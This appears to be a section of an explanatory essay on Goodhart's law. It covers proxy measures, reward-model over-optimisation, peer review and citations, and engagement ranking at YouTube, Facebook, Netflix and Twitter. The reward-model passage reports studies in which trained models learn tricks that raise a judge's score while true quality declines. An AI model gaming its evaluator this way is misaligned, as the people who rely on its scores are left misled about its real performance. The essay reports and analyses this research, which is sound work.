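- Regressional: the measure is the goal plus noise, so selecting for the measure also selects for noise. In the first worked case, the story chosen by forecast has an expected reaction 1.41 standard deviations above average but merit only 0.85 above.
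- Extremal: selection reaches unusual cases where the old relationship no longer holds. Longer stories may be better within the usual range of lengths, but a forecaster that had learned this might favour one that never ends.
- Causal: someone changes the measure without changing the goal. An editor can increase a story's votes by moving it to the top of the page, which leaves the prose as it was.
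- Adversarial: other people, with goals of their own, respond to the measure. The writers who put all their hours into appeal are an example.

Manheim and Garrabrant call one adversarial version the cobra effect, after a probably embellished story from colonial India in which the authorities offered a reward for dead cobras and people bred cobras to collect it.

These variants call for different responses. Regressional error alone makes selection less effective but not harmful, because r·f·m(n) keeps rising as n grows. An editor whose forecasts are only noisy should therefore consider more candidates. If writers are gaming the forecast, considering more candidates doesn't help, and the editor has to change what the writers are rewarded for.

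### Over-optimisation of reward models

Reward models are useful for studying Goodhart's law because researchers can control how hard they select. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) avoided the cost of human labels by using a large "gold" reward model in place of people. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers trained smaller reward models on those labels. They then used the smaller models to select answers or to train a model that writes them, and scored the results with the gold model. As optimisation continued, the gold score rose and then fell, while the smaller model's score kept climbing.

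For best-of-n selection, they found that the gold score followed

gold score = d(α − βd)

where d measures how far selection has moved the answers from the original model's usual output, and α and β are constants fitted to the data. The score peaks at d = α/2β. Larger n raises d slowly, from about 1.35 at n = 16 to 2.4 at n = 1,000. The smaller models with more parameters had a lower β, so the researchers could select harder before the score fell.

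Gao and colleagues point out that normally distributed noise can't explain a decline, because the gold score would then always rise with the smaller model's score. They mainly suspect the extremal variant, as when a reward model keeps rewarding length after extra length has stopped helping. In his lecture *Over-Optimization and RLHF’s Bad Reputation*, Lambert distinguishes over-optimisation from overfitting, in which a model memorises its training examples and does worse on new ones. An over-optimised model improves on the measured objective, even on new examples, but the objective is the wrong one.

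The experiment tests only whether a smaller model keeps agreeing with the model that labelled its data. Human labels would add a further gap between what people chose and what was good, which Gao and colleagues acknowledge they didn't capture.

A proxy with errors need not produce a decline. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives a simple counterexample, in which a proxy that is always too high by the same amount still ranks every answer correctly. The effect of errors depends on which answers they favour and how large the rare ones are. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak version of Goodhart's law, in which further optimisation is useless for the true goal, from a strong version, in which it does harm. They prove that the distribution of large errors determines which version holds.

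Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) work this out for best-of-n selection in *Whether or Where?*. They assume that quality has an upper limit and that errors don't depend on quality. With normal errors, adding candidates keeps improving the expected quality of the selected answer. With errors from a Laplace distribution, where large errors are more common, the improvement levels off. When very large errors are more common still, selection eventually does no better than a random pick, because the top score almost always belongs to an answer with an enormous error. If the worst answers instead have the most variable errors, selection can do worse than random even when the errors are normal.

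Average accuracy is a poor guide to these extremes. With 64 candidates, nearly half the winners come from the top 1 per cent of scores, so a fault confined to that 1 per cent can ruin the selection while barely changing the average. Gui and colleagues checked 13 reward models on five tasks, with 32 candidate answers per prompt. In six of the 65 model-task combinations, answers in the top eighth of scores were correct less often than average, and all six involved writing code. One model selected correct answers most often when it had two candidates, and its success rate was about 6 percentage points lower with 32. Harmful selection was therefore uncommon in these public data, though larger candidate pools might reveal more of it.

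Merit targets can fail in the same way. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, trained language models to satisfy an LLM judge that scored medical and scientific answers against written criteria. Every 20 steps, they had a stronger judge grade answers to a separate set of questions. For the main medical model, the stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2 per cent around step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score for the same answers kept rising, to 72 per cent. On the scientific questions, the stronger judge's score fell about 22 points from its peak.

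The stronger judge is also a model and could be wrong, but a constant bias in either judge wouldn't make the two scores move in opposite directions. Yang and colleagues think the models were learning easy ways to meet criteria that recur across prompts. A tidy bulleted summary, for instance, can satisfy "well-organized" regardless of the answer's content. They left out a random 30 to 50 per cent of the criteria at each step so that no single trick always raised the score. This reduced the late decline but didn't eliminate it.

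For the editor, this means g can fall as well as r. Writers rewarded by a merit judge would spend their time improving merit only if that were the easiest way to raise the judge's score. A merit target removes the incentive to please the audience, but writers may try to please the judge instead.

### When more engagement means less welfare

People's reactions can also be a misleading guide to what they want. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) compares a social media user to a party guest who absent-mindedly eats a whole bowl of potato chips. A host who refills the bowl, thinking the guest wants more, may make the guest's evening worse.

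Their model divides the user into an impulsive "system 1" and a reflective "system 2". The user views items one after another. While system 2 is still interested, each item is worth v on average and costs W, the value of whatever else the user could be doing. After each item, system 2 stays interested with probability q. Each item also has a probability p of tempting system 1, in which case the user goes on to the next item whatever system 2 wants. The researchers call p the content's moreishness. If the user visits at all, the expected results are:

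- items viewed = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)
- welfare = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

The first term in each formula comes from the part of the session the user wants. The second comes from the overrun, when the user gains nothing and loses W per item. Users foresee this on average and stay away if their expected welfare is negative.

Let v = 2, W = 1 and q = 0.8, and suppose a platform makes its content more moreish without making it any better:

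| Moreishness (p) | Items viewed | Welfare |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 9 | 1 |
| 5/6 | 10 | 0 |
| above 5/6 | 0 | 0 |

As moreishness rises, engagement doubles while the user's welfare falls to zero, and then the user abruptly quits. The platform therefore gets its longest sessions when the user gains nothing from visiting. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that this holds in general when only moreishness changes.

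Now suppose the platform leaves p at 0 and offers content that stays interesting for longer, raising q to 8/9. The user again views nine items, but welfare is 9 instead of 1. A platform that records only session length can't distinguish this case from the previous one. The platform in the model gets this wrong even though it wants users to be happy, because it assumes that people do what they want to do. Moreishness isn't always bad. If content that is harder to put down is also more valuable, engagement and welfare can rise together for a while before they diverge.

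The model assumes that the reflective self is right about what the user wants. This is plausible for someone who regrets an evening of scrolling, but people can also feel guilty about pleasures that did them no harm. Welfare in this sense also differs from merit. A user might be glad to have watched a mediocre video, and a forecast of considered satisfaction wouldn't show that the video was mediocre.

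### When the forecast changes the reaction

The selection formula also assumes that the forecast does not affect the reaction. That is reasonable if the editor keeps the forecast private, but publishing it, or using it to arrange the page, can change how readers respond. Researchers call this performative prediction.

Suppose a story would get 100 votes if nobody saw a forecast, and every two votes in a published forecast bring in one more from readers who look for likely hits. If the site publishes a forecast of 100, the story gets 150 votes and the forecast is wrong. If it publishes 200, the story gets 200 votes and the forecast is right, although it caused half of them. A forecast can also make itself wrong, as when an author sees a prediction of failure and rewrites the story.

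Publishing forecasts makes a forecaster look more accurate than it is, because readers partly follow what it publishes. In the first worked case, suppose this adds each story's forecast, in standard deviations from the average, to its reaction. The correlation between forecast and reaction then rises from 0.80 to 0.95, while the correlation between forecast and merit stays at 0.48. Even a forecaster that assigned scores at random would have a correlation of 0.71 with the reaction. Experimenters have tested how far people follow published rankings by showing them false rankings of songs.

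The product r·f requires the forecaster's errors to be independent of the reaction, but they now influence it. A developer who measured both correlations after publication would get r = 0.57 and f = 0.95, and multiplying them would give 0.54, an overestimate of the correlation between forecasts and merit. To measure the forecaster's accuracy without this influence, the developer could withhold the forecasts for a random sample of stories, so that they don't affect placement, and test the forecaster on that sample.

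## Human studies that measure popularity and merit separately

The selection formula depends on r, the correlation between reaction and merit. Estimating r requires independent measurements of how an audience reacted to a set of works and how good those works are. Researchers have plenty of data on audience reaction, but for merit they have had to use stand-ins, such as reviewers' scores, and the results depend heavily on which stand-in they chose.

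### Songs with and without download counts

*Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (Salganik, Dodds and Watts, 2006) reports two experiments on Music Lab, a website the researchers built. Visitors could play 48 songs by unknown bands, rate them from one to five stars and download the ones they wanted. The experiments had 7,149 and 7,192 participants, mostly teenagers and young adults. In each experiment, a random fifth of the participants saw only the names of the bands and songs. The researchers split the rest at random among eight "worlds", where participants also saw how often earlier visitors to their own world had downloaded each song. Every count started at zero, so the songs' popularity developed independently in each world.

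In both runs, downloads were more unequal in all eight worlds than among the independent listeners. They were also harder to predict. Salganik and colleagues compared each song's market share between every pair of worlds, then did the same for random halves of the independent group, to see how much difference chance alone would produce. The worlds differed more than the halves did. Both effects were larger in the second run, where the site listed songs in order of downloads instead of scattering them over a grid. (The second run also drew a different crowd, 74 per cent female instead of 36, so the comparison between runs is less secure than the one within each run.)

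Salganik and colleagues measured a song's quality by its share of downloads among the independent listeners. The best songs by this measure rarely did poorly and the worst rarely did well, but a song in between could rank almost anywhere.

This "quality" is still a reaction. It reflects the participants' tastes, as the researchers acknowledge, and a panel of musicians might have ranked the songs quite differently. It is also partly a reaction to the names, because independent listeners chose what to play from those alone. The median visitor played one song, so an intriguing band name could win downloads by getting a song played more. By comparing what people choose on their own with what they choose when they can see other people's choices, the experiment shows that visible counts can make popularity differ from private preference, but it provides no estimate of r.

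*Quantifying Social Influence in an Online Cultural Market* (Krumme, Cebrian and colleagues, 2012) reanalysed the data and found that download counts affected which songs people played, but not whether they downloaded a song once they had played it. The share of players who downloaded a song should therefore be less distorted than the total number of downloads. In the first run, this share also had a correlation of 0.87 with listeners' average star rating for the song. Developers who know how many people saw each item could train a forecaster on rates instead of counts, although the people who choose to play a song aren't a random sample of listeners.

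In *Leading the Herd Astray*, Salganik and Watts (2008) inverted the songs' download counts in a music market with 12,207 participants, so that the least popular song appeared to be the most popular. For most songs, the false popularity became real over time, but the very best songs, as judged by listeners' own preferences, recovered in the long run. The inversion also weakened the correlation between appeal and popularity, and people downloaded fewer songs overall.

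*Self Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes* describes how such a recovery can happen. If enough people ignore the counts and choose the better option, its count rises, which gives later visitors a reason to choose it too. This takes time, so a developer who collects votes after a week may do so before any correction. The amount of distortion also depends on the site. In *Taming the Unpredictability of Cultural Markets with Social Influence*, Abeliuk, Berbeglia and colleagues report a later experiment in which social influence did not inevitably make outcomes unpredictable.

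### Reviewers' scores and later citations

Research papers come closer to having a separate measure of merit, because expert reviewers score them before most readers have reacted. In *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, Cortes and Lawrence (2021) followed up the papers submitted in 2014 to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference that they had chaired. Reviewers had scored each paper's quality from 1 to 10. Seven years later, Cortes and Lawrence looked up the papers' citation counts and took logarithms, so that a few heavily cited papers wouldn't dominate the result.

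Cortes and Lawrence found no detectable relationship between quality scores and citations among the 414 accepted papers (the correlation was 0.05, with a standard error of 0.05). They traced 680 of the 1,264 rejected papers, most of which had appeared at other venues, and found a correlation of 0.22. One rejected paper had more citations than all but two of the accepted ones. They concluded that the reviewers had been good at identifying poor papers but bad at identifying good ones.

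The reviewers had also said whether each paper might have a major impact on part of the NeurIPS community or was incremental, which is closer to a forecast of reaction. Among accepted papers, these answers had a correlation of 0.16 with citations. The reviewers' predictions of impact tracked citations better than their judgments of the same papers' merit did, though the difference is uncertain because each correlation has a standard error of about 0.05. The best predictor was reviewers' confidence in their own reviews, with a correlation of 0.25. Cortes and Lawrence suspect that reviewers feel more confident about clearly written papers, which other researchers also find easier to cite.

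### Restriction of range

Restriction of range explains part of the contrast between accepted and rejected papers. Acceptance depends on the scores, so accepted papers have similar scores. These small differences can't account for much of the variation in citations, so the correlation between scores and citations is lower among accepted papers, even if the underlying relationship is the same at every score level.

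Write ρ for the correlation among all submissions, and u for the standard deviation of scores in the selected group divided by the standard deviation among all submissions. If scores and log citations follow normal distributions and selection depends only on the score, the correlation within the group is

ρu / √(1 − ρ² + ρ²u²)

For the top quarter of submissions, u (the standard deviation of scores in the group divided by that of the whole pool) is about 0.49, so a correlation of 0.5 in the whole pool falls to 0.27 among the accepted papers. Scores vary more in the bottom three quarters, where u is about 0.73, so the correlation falls less there.

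NeurIPS accepted about a quarter of its submissions in 2014. At that rate, a correlation of 0.3 across all submissions would produce correlations of 0.22 among the rejected papers and 0.15 among the accepted ones. Cortes and Lawrence found 0.22 for rejected papers and 0.05 for accepted papers, which is about two standard errors below 0.15. Reviewers may have been worse at ranking the better papers, but comparing 0.05 directly with 0.22 overstates the evidence for this. Chairs could also have lowered the correlation among accepted papers by accepting low-scoring papers that they thought were promising and that went on to do well.

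More recent figures come from ICLR, another machine-learning conference, which publishes its review scores. *Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment* (Huang and Zhou, 2026) mainly tests LLM judges, but it also compares human scores with citations for 126 submissions to ICLR 2025. Huang and Zhou contrast their results with those of *An Open Review of OpenReview* (2020), which covers submissions to ICLR 2020 and contains the figures they quote.

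| Submissions | Whole sample | Accepted | Rejected |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| NeurIPS 2014 | – | 0.05 | 0.22 |
| ICLR 2020 | – | 0.17 (posters only) | 0.22 (including withdrawn papers) |
| ICLR 2025 | 0.57 | 0.43 | 0.41 |

The ICLR figures are rank correlations, which compare the order of the papers by score with their order by citations. *An Open Review of OpenReview* attributes most of the overall trend for ICLR 2020 to exposure, since high-scoring papers get into the conference and gain readers there. Calculating the correlation separately for accepted and rejected papers removes that effect, but it also narrows the range of scores. That alone can lower the correlation, so a lower correlation within each group isn't enough to show that exposure was responsible for the overall trend.

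The ICLR 2025 figures are higher partly because of how Huang and Zhou drew their sample. They took 30 papers at each score from 2 to 8, along with the few available at the extremes, whereas most real submissions have scores near the middle. Widening the range of scores in this way raises the correlation. Judging by the reliability figures they report, scores in the full pool are only about half as spread out as in their sample. Correcting for this difference would reduce 0.57 to roughly 0.35, close to the 0.3 that fits the rejected NeurIPS papers. They also left out papers with no citations and counted citations over only 17 months. Only 34 of the papers were rejected, so the true correlation for rejected papers could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.65.

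Huang and Zhou also quote a correlation of −0.003 between review scores and a measure of how far a paper disrupted the field, based on 8,586 accepted papers from 2017 to 2025. The figure comes from Huang's earlier *Catalyst Papers in Artificial Intelligence Research* (2026), which builds a network of citations between ICLR papers. Because it concerns disruption, it isn't evidence about the number of citations. It also has the same restriction of range, since it covers only accepted papers.

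### How noisy peer review is

A weak correlation between review scores and citations could mean that citations are a poor guide to merit, or that review scores are. Peer review is noisy. In 2014, the NeurIPS chairs sent about a tenth of submissions to two independent committees. The committees disagreed about whether to accept 43 of the 166 papers that completed the process, and each would have accepted only about half of the other's choices. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (2023) describes how later chairs repeated the experiment in 2021 and again found that about half the accepted list would change if a different committee reviewed the submissions.

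The two committees' average scores in 2014 had a correlation of 0.55. If the disagreement is random, the highest correlation these scores can have with any other quantity is √0.55, or about 0.74. Correcting for this would raise a pooled correlation of 0.3 to about 0.4. The relationship between reviewers' shared opinion and citations is therefore somewhat stronger than the uncorrected correlation suggests, but probably not very strong.

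Their shared opinion may also be wrong. Cortes and Lawrence give the example of two committees that accept papers based on how many references they contain, and so agree perfectly but choose badly. Reviewers and later readers might also respond to the same irrelevant feature, such as a fashionable topic, which would raise the correlation even if neither group recognised merit.

### Citations and replication

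Repeating an experiment tests a paper without relying on anyone's opinion of it. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy (2021), in *Nonreplicable publications are cited more than replicable ones*, studied 80 papers that three large projects had tried to replicate, covering psychology, economics, and the journals *Nature* and *Science*. A replication succeeded if it found a statistically significant effect in the original direction. By the end of 2019, papers that failed to replicate had on average 153 more citations than those that replicated, or about 16 more a year. In a sample of citations made after a failed replication, only 12 per cent acknowledged the failure.

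Experts in the field bet on the results before the replications, and their bets predicted the outcomes well. The papers they expected not to replicate tended to have more citations. On this evidence, researchers could tell which findings were doubtful but still cited them. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy suggest that journals hold interesting results to a lower standard, though they note that their data can't test this.

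In a 2024 blog post with the same title as the paper, *nonreplicable publications are cited more than replicable ones*, the statistician Andrew Gelman points out that the press release misreported 153 more citations as "153 times more". He also agrees with a correspondent, Carol Ting, that it is a mistake to label a finding replicable or nonreplicable based on whether one repeat reaches statistical significance. A sound result can fail to reach it by chance.

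Raff (2022), in *Does the Market of Citations Reward Reproducible Work?*, reanalysed Serra-Garcia and Gneezy's data and couldn't reproduce their result. Raff objects that their Poisson regression assumes that the variance of citation counts equals the mean, when the mean was 438 and the variance 504,639. Their robust standard errors allow for extra variance, which weakens this objection. The sample is a bigger problem, because the shared data contained 139 cases and Raff couldn't determine how the original researchers had arrived at 80. With all 139, none of six versions of the analysis showed more citations for papers that failed to replicate. Raff also modelled each field separately and found no relationship between replication and citations in the three original fields, but more citations for replicable work in medicine and machine learning. Raff chose many of the machine-learning papers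 out of personal interest, so they may not be typical.

In *Citation counts and journal impact factors do not capture some indicators*, Dougherty and Horne (2022) examined 190 replication attempts, 80 of which succeeded. Citation counts didn't predict which attempts succeeded, and the data favoured no relationship over a relationship by about 13 to 1. In a separate set of 45,144 articles, citation counts were also poor predictors of statistical reporting errors and the strength of the evidence.

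Later work also disputes the claim that replication failures go unnoticed. Clark, Connor and Isch (2023), in *Failing to replicate predicts citation declines in psychology*, followed 228 psychology papers that had failed to replicate and estimated that citations fell by 14 per cent on average after the failure became public. This is a correction, but a small one if the original findings were false.

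These studies suggest that citations are a poor guide to whether a result will replicate, but they don't firmly establish that unreliable work gets more citations. They also cover only published papers, and selection for publication can itself create a negative relationship between citations and reliability. Suppose half of 100 manuscripts are interesting and half are reliable, independently of each other, and journals reject only the 25 that are neither. Among the 75 published papers, every dull one is reliable, but only half of the interesting ones are. If researchers cite the interesting papers more, citations and reliability will be negatively related among published papers, even though interest and reliability were unrelated among the manuscripts.

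Replication also measures only one part of merit. A trivial finding may replicate every time, and a paper whose main result fails to replicate may still have introduced a method that others rightly cite.

### Complex writing as a signal of quality

Readers and reviewers also rely on features of the text, and the value of such a feature can change when authors get a new tool. Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, collected 2.1 million preprints posted between January 2018 and June 2024. They compared abstracts written before 2023 with versions rewritten by a language model, and used the differences in wording to identify probable AI assistance. They measured complexity by sentence length and syllables per word. Their proxy for quality was whether each preprint posted since 2023 had reached a peer-reviewed journal or conference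 by June 2024.

More complex writing went with a higher chance of publication among papers written without AI help, but a lower chance among AI-assisted papers. Kusumegi and colleagues found the same reversal in the review scores of 7,243 submissions to ICLR 2024. Their explanation is that fluent, complicated prose used to require some command of the subject, whereas a language model can produce it as easily for weak research as for strong research. This fits the earlier argument that producers respond when one way of raising a score becomes easy.

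The study can't show that AI assistance caused the change. The detector was applied only to abstracts and misses authors who edit the model's text heavily, and researchers who use AI may differ from those who don't. Both measures of quality come from peer review. Reviewers who recognise and dislike machine-written prose might reject a paper because of its style, which would produce a similar reversal even if the research were sound. The papers were also written when language models were much weaker, so the pattern may have changed since.

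An evaluator trained on older papers could easily have learned to score complex prose higher. It would then favour weaker papers among AI-assisted work, and its accuracy on older papers would not reveal the problem.

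## Engagement as the target in recommender systems

Recommender systems choose which posts, videos or films to show each user of a site, usually by predicting how that user will react. Large companies have run them this way for more than a decade. Company statements, leaked documents and a few outside studies record what happened when choosing content by predicted reaction conflicted with the companies' stated goals.

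### How a feed adds up its forecasts

When someone opens a feed, the system collects candidate posts and predicts, for each one, the probability that this person will like it, comment on it, share it and so on. It multiplies each probability by a weight and adds up the results:

score = w₁·P(like) + w₂·P(comment) + w₃·P(share) + …

Platforms put the posts with the highest predicted engagement scores at the top. Cunningham (2023) explains in *Ranking by Engagement* that the best predictors of whether a person will engage with a post are often their past engagement with similar posts and other people's engagement with that post. Platforms also make hundreds of smaller adjustments, such as demoting suspected spam.

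Suppose the feed has to rank a friend's holiday photograph and a post that starts arguments. A like has a weight of 1, and the company is deciding whether to give a comment a weight of 5 or 30.

| Post | P(like) | P(comment) | Score with comments at 5 | Score with comments at 30 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Photograph | 0.20 | 0.01 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Argument | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.20 | 0.95 |

The photograph ranks first at the lower weight and the argument at the higher one, with the order reversing once the weight passes 7.5. The forecasts are the same in both cases, and all of them may be accurate. A company can check its forecasts against what users do, but it can't determine from their behaviour how many likes a comment is worth, because that depends on what the company wants.

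According to Cunningham, company leaders mostly want retention, meaning that users keep coming back over months and years, and engagement is a means to it. *Multi-Objective Recommendation via Multivariate Policy Learning* (2024) treats the weights as something to choose so as to maximise a long-term goal such as retention. Choosing them is hard, and Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues (2024) report no consensus on the best method in *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking*, which draws on a one-day workshop whose 18 participants included staff from seven large platforms. Experiments on retention have to be large and long, so a company can try only a few combinations of weights. Records of ordinary use are plentiful, but people who comment a lot also differ in other ways from people who don't. In practice, companies usually decide whether to launch a change after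 one or two weeks of testing.

### YouTube's clicks, watch time and surveys

In 2011, YouTube used a recommender trained to maximise views. Cristos Goodrow, who took over search and recommendations that year, describes the result in Business Insider's *The 'terrifying' moment in 2012 when YouTube changed its entire philosophy* (2015). Someone looking for footage of a fight would click on a picture of a punch and find a man in his living room talking about the fight. The user would then try another video, and each disappointing video counted as a view. Goodrow's team wanted to recommend videos that viewers got value from, and noticed that people were switching videos without finishing them.

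In March 2012 YouTube made watch time its main measure. Daily views fell by about 20 per cent, while the number of visitors held steady and watch time rose. Some creators called to complain, including one who had quit a job to make what Goodrow considered misleading videos. In a post that year, *Why We Focus on Watch Time*, YouTube took longer viewing as a sign that people were happier with what they had found, and added that it gave creators more chances to earn revenue. Longer viewing also let YouTube show more advertisements. The company accepted a fall in daily views, its best-known measure, but this is weak evidence of what it would do if a better measure reduced its revenue.

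Watch time was also an imperfect measure of what viewers valued. In a 2021 account for YouTube, Goodrow recalls staying up late watching random videos when he could have been learning a language. YouTube therefore asks some viewers to rate a video from one to five stars, and counts only the time spent on videos rated four or five as "valued watchtime". Engineers trained a model to predict the ratings other viewers would give, and they check it against real answers kept out of the training data. The change took years, and Fortune (2019) reported that YouTube had not yet settled how a "quality watch time" measure would work. YouTube wouldn't tell Fortune whether it had abandoned plain watch time.

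For news and science, YouTube relies on human evaluators rather than viewer satisfaction because, as Goodrow points out, someone may be very satisfied by a video claiming that the Earth is flat. The evaluators follow published guidelines, asking whether a video delivers on its promise, what expertise it needs and what reputation the speaker has. YouTube uses models trained on their judgements to promote "authoritative" videos and demote "borderline" ones. It thus uses a reaction target for entertainment and lets a merit target overrule it for information. Hume's remarks on the purposes of poetry and history imply roughly the same boundary.

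The effect of such corrections on watch time depends on when one measures it. Goodrow reported in 2021 that watch time rose by 0.5 per cent over two and a half months after YouTube demoted tabloid-style videos. Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues cite an earlier account by Goodrow, in which watch time was down 0.5 per cent after three weeks but had recovered and grown by three months. The two accounts can both be true, and if they are, a two-week test would have counted against a change that increased watch time within three months.

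The Mozilla Foundation argues that YouTube still puts engagement ahead of people's well-being, whatever the company claims to optimise. Goodrow's account doesn't include the weights YouTube gives to different signals, so it can't show whether Mozilla is right.

### Facebook's "meaningful social interactions"

In January 2018, Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, announced that the News Feed would encourage people to interact with friends and family instead of passively watching and reading. Hagey and Horwitz (2021), in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, use internal documents to reconstruct what followed. The stated aim was to strengthen relationships and improve users' well-being, and Zuckerberg expected time spent on the site to fall. Staff also discussed a less public motive. Comments, likes and reshares had declined through 2017, and staff feared that people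 might eventually stop using Facebook.

The company adopted a measure called meaningful social interactions, or MSI. A like earned one point, an emoji reaction or a reshare without text earned five, and a significant comment or reshare earned 30, with multipliers for how closely the people were connected. Merril and Oremus (2021), in *Five points for anger, one for a ‘like’*, report that the ranking had already counted each emoji reaction, including "angry", as five likes since 2017. As reported, the points depended on the kind of interaction and on who took part, so an argument could earn as many points as a friendly exchange.

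The change worked by the company's business measures. In tests that August, time spent fell as predicted, comments declined more slowly and the number of daily users mostly improved. Evidence that it achieved its declared aim of improving well-being is harder to find. Facebook surveyed 100,000 people and, as Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues note, found no difference in general well-being between users with the new ranking and a group kept off it for six months. Ranking changes rarely have a detectable effect on such broad measures, so this result doesn't rule out a benefit.

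Facebook's data scientists surveyed users repeatedly that summer and found that many thought their feeds had got worse. In the autumn Jonah Peretti, the head of BuzzFeed, emailed a Facebook official about a post on things that "almost all white people are guilty of saying". It had drawn 16,000 comments, many of them attacks on BuzzFeed or arguments about race, while the company's self-care articles and animal posts did poorly. Peretti's staff felt pressure to "make bad content or underperform". In an internal report from April 2019, a Polish party's social media team estimated that the negative share of its posts had risen from half to 80 per cent because of the algorithm.

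These sources had their own interests. BuzzFeed depended on Facebook for traffic, and a political party that has become more hostile may want to blame an algorithm. A Facebook spokesman also pointed out that some partisan divisions had been growing for decades before the company existed. But Facebook's own researchers reached a similar view after finding in internal data that misinformation and violent content were unusually common among reshares. In the earlier model, the writers who put all their hours into appeal behaved much like these publishers.

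Facebook's integrity team, which works on content quality, proposed removing a boost for posts that the system expected long chains of people to reshare. Early tests on political and health posts reduced false content, and Facebook made the change for those topics in spring 2020. When the team proposed extending it to all other topics, Zuckerberg was open to testing but, according to a memo by the team's leader, would not launch it if there was "a material tradeoff with MSI impact". An undated internal Facebook plan for similar demotions also lists MSI among the "core growth metrics" to check, so changes meant to correct MSI were themselves evaluated using MSI.

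This history only partly fits the definition of substitution. Nobody at Facebook seems to have set out in 2018 to reward outrage, but where the formula's points departed from the stated aim, the ranking followed the points. By 2020, executives had heard about the problem and kept most of the formula anyway, so from then on the mismatch was a trade-off they had accepted.

### Posts that users called bad for the world

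Facebook measured the same trade-off in another test. *Facebook Struggles to Balance Civility and Growth* (Roose, Isaac and Frenkel, 2020) describes experiments in which staff asked users whether posts they had seen were good or bad for the world. Users were more likely to answer "bad" for posts that had reached many people. The team trained a model to predict which posts users would call bad, and demoted those posts. This reduced the objectionable material users saw, but they also opened Facebook less often.

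The team then demoted a larger set of posts less strongly. This left more objectionable posts in the feed but didn't reduce how often people opened Facebook or how long they stayed, and the company approved the change. A spokesman told Roose and colleagues that Facebook had never changed the feed solely because of the effect on time spent. In its summary of the first test, however, the team gave the drop in visits as the reason for trying something else.

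Facebook's later corrections targeted particular topics. In 2021 it began to give less weight to how likely people were to comment on or share political posts. *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024* (2025) tracks 40 news organisations and 21 other pages while Facebook demoted news and politics. Reactions to the news organisations' posts fell by 78 per cent between 2021 and 2024, while reactions to the other pages rose. Low-quality sources lost the most, but sound reporting lost readers too. Reactions to news rose again after Facebook reversed the policy in 2025. Reactions only indirectly measure how many people saw the posts, but the rise for the other pages makes a general loss of interest in Facebook an unlikely explanation.

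### Netflix's stars and thumbs

Netflix moved from something close to a judgement of merit towards a reaction. Its aim was to help members find something they would enjoy. *The Netflix Recommender System* (Gomez-Uribe and Hunt, 2015) describes how the company tested algorithms by whether members kept subscribing and how much they watched. Members had long rated titles from one to five stars, but Netflix found little correlation between the ratings and viewing (The Washington Times, 2017). Members gave high ratings to prestige documentaries and low ones to popular romantic comedies and action films, according to The Fader's *Netflix Has Scrapped Its Star Ratings System* (2017).

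In 2016 Netflix tested thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings with hundreds of thousands of members. Samuelson (2017), in *Netflix Is Replacing Star Ratings With Thumbs Up or Thumbs Down*, reports that the thumbs drew 200 per cent more ratings than the stars, or three times as many. (What's on Netflix's *Why Netflix Removed Its 5-Star Ratings* quotes an account that puts it at only twice as many.) The thumbs replaced the stars in April 2017. This also changed the question members were answering. According to Netflix's *Goodbye Stars, Hello Thumbs*, a thumbs-up means that a member likes a title and wants similar suggestions. Todd Yellin, the executive in charge, said that Netflix had made ratings less important because behaviour was the more important signal.

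Many members had apparently been rating films as critics would. A five-star documentary that nobody starts is a poor recommendation, so Netflix had good reason to ask a different question. The members may still have been right about the documentaries. Star ratings would be more useful than viewing figures for compiling a list of the best films on the service, and an evaluator trained on either would learn something real about films. Viewing figures also don't show that people watched what they would have chosen on reflection, since the potato-chip model applies to films too.

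Netflix has not reported any loss of engagement from the correction. The change brought in more feedback and moved the ranking closer to what people watched, so the company never faced Facebook's choice. Its difficulty since then has been missing data, because a member may take weeks to finish a show and some never press the thumbs-up or thumbs-down button. A post by Netflix (2024) describes "reward engineering", in which staff repeatedly revise the quantity that the recommender maximises, test each version, and aim for long-term satisfaction.

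### What Twitter's ranking selected

Company histories don't show how far engagement ranking departs from what users want. In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) measured this for Twitter, now X, from outside the company. In February 2023, they recruited 806 American users who installed a browser extension that collected the first ten tweets Twitter's ranking would have shown each user, while hiding them. The researchers also collected the ten newest tweets from accounts each user followed. Participants then answered questions about all the tweets in random order.

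Milli and colleagues preregistered their hypotheses and analysis plan. The table shows the effect of Twitter's ranking relative to showing the newest tweets, in standard deviations.

| Outcome | Difference |
| --- | --- |
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 |
| The same, political tweets only | +0.75 |
| Partisanship of political tweets | +0.24 |
| Hostility to the reader's political opponents or own side | +0.24 |
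| Reader's feelings towards the opposing side | −0.17 |
| Reader wants to see tweets like this | +0.06 |
| The same, political tweets only | −0.18 |

If the answers followed bell curves, a random tweet from the ranked ten would be angrier than a random recent one about 63 per cent of the time, and readers would want a random recent political tweet more than a random ranked one about 55 per cent of the time. Ranking therefore has a substantial effect on anger but a small one on preference. The results were similar when the language model GPT-4, rather than the readers, labelled the tweets.

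Readers reported that the ranked tweets left them happier, but also angrier, sadder and more anxious. Milli and colleagues had expected happiness to rise and the other three emotions to fall, since a company that wants people to return should want them in a good mood.

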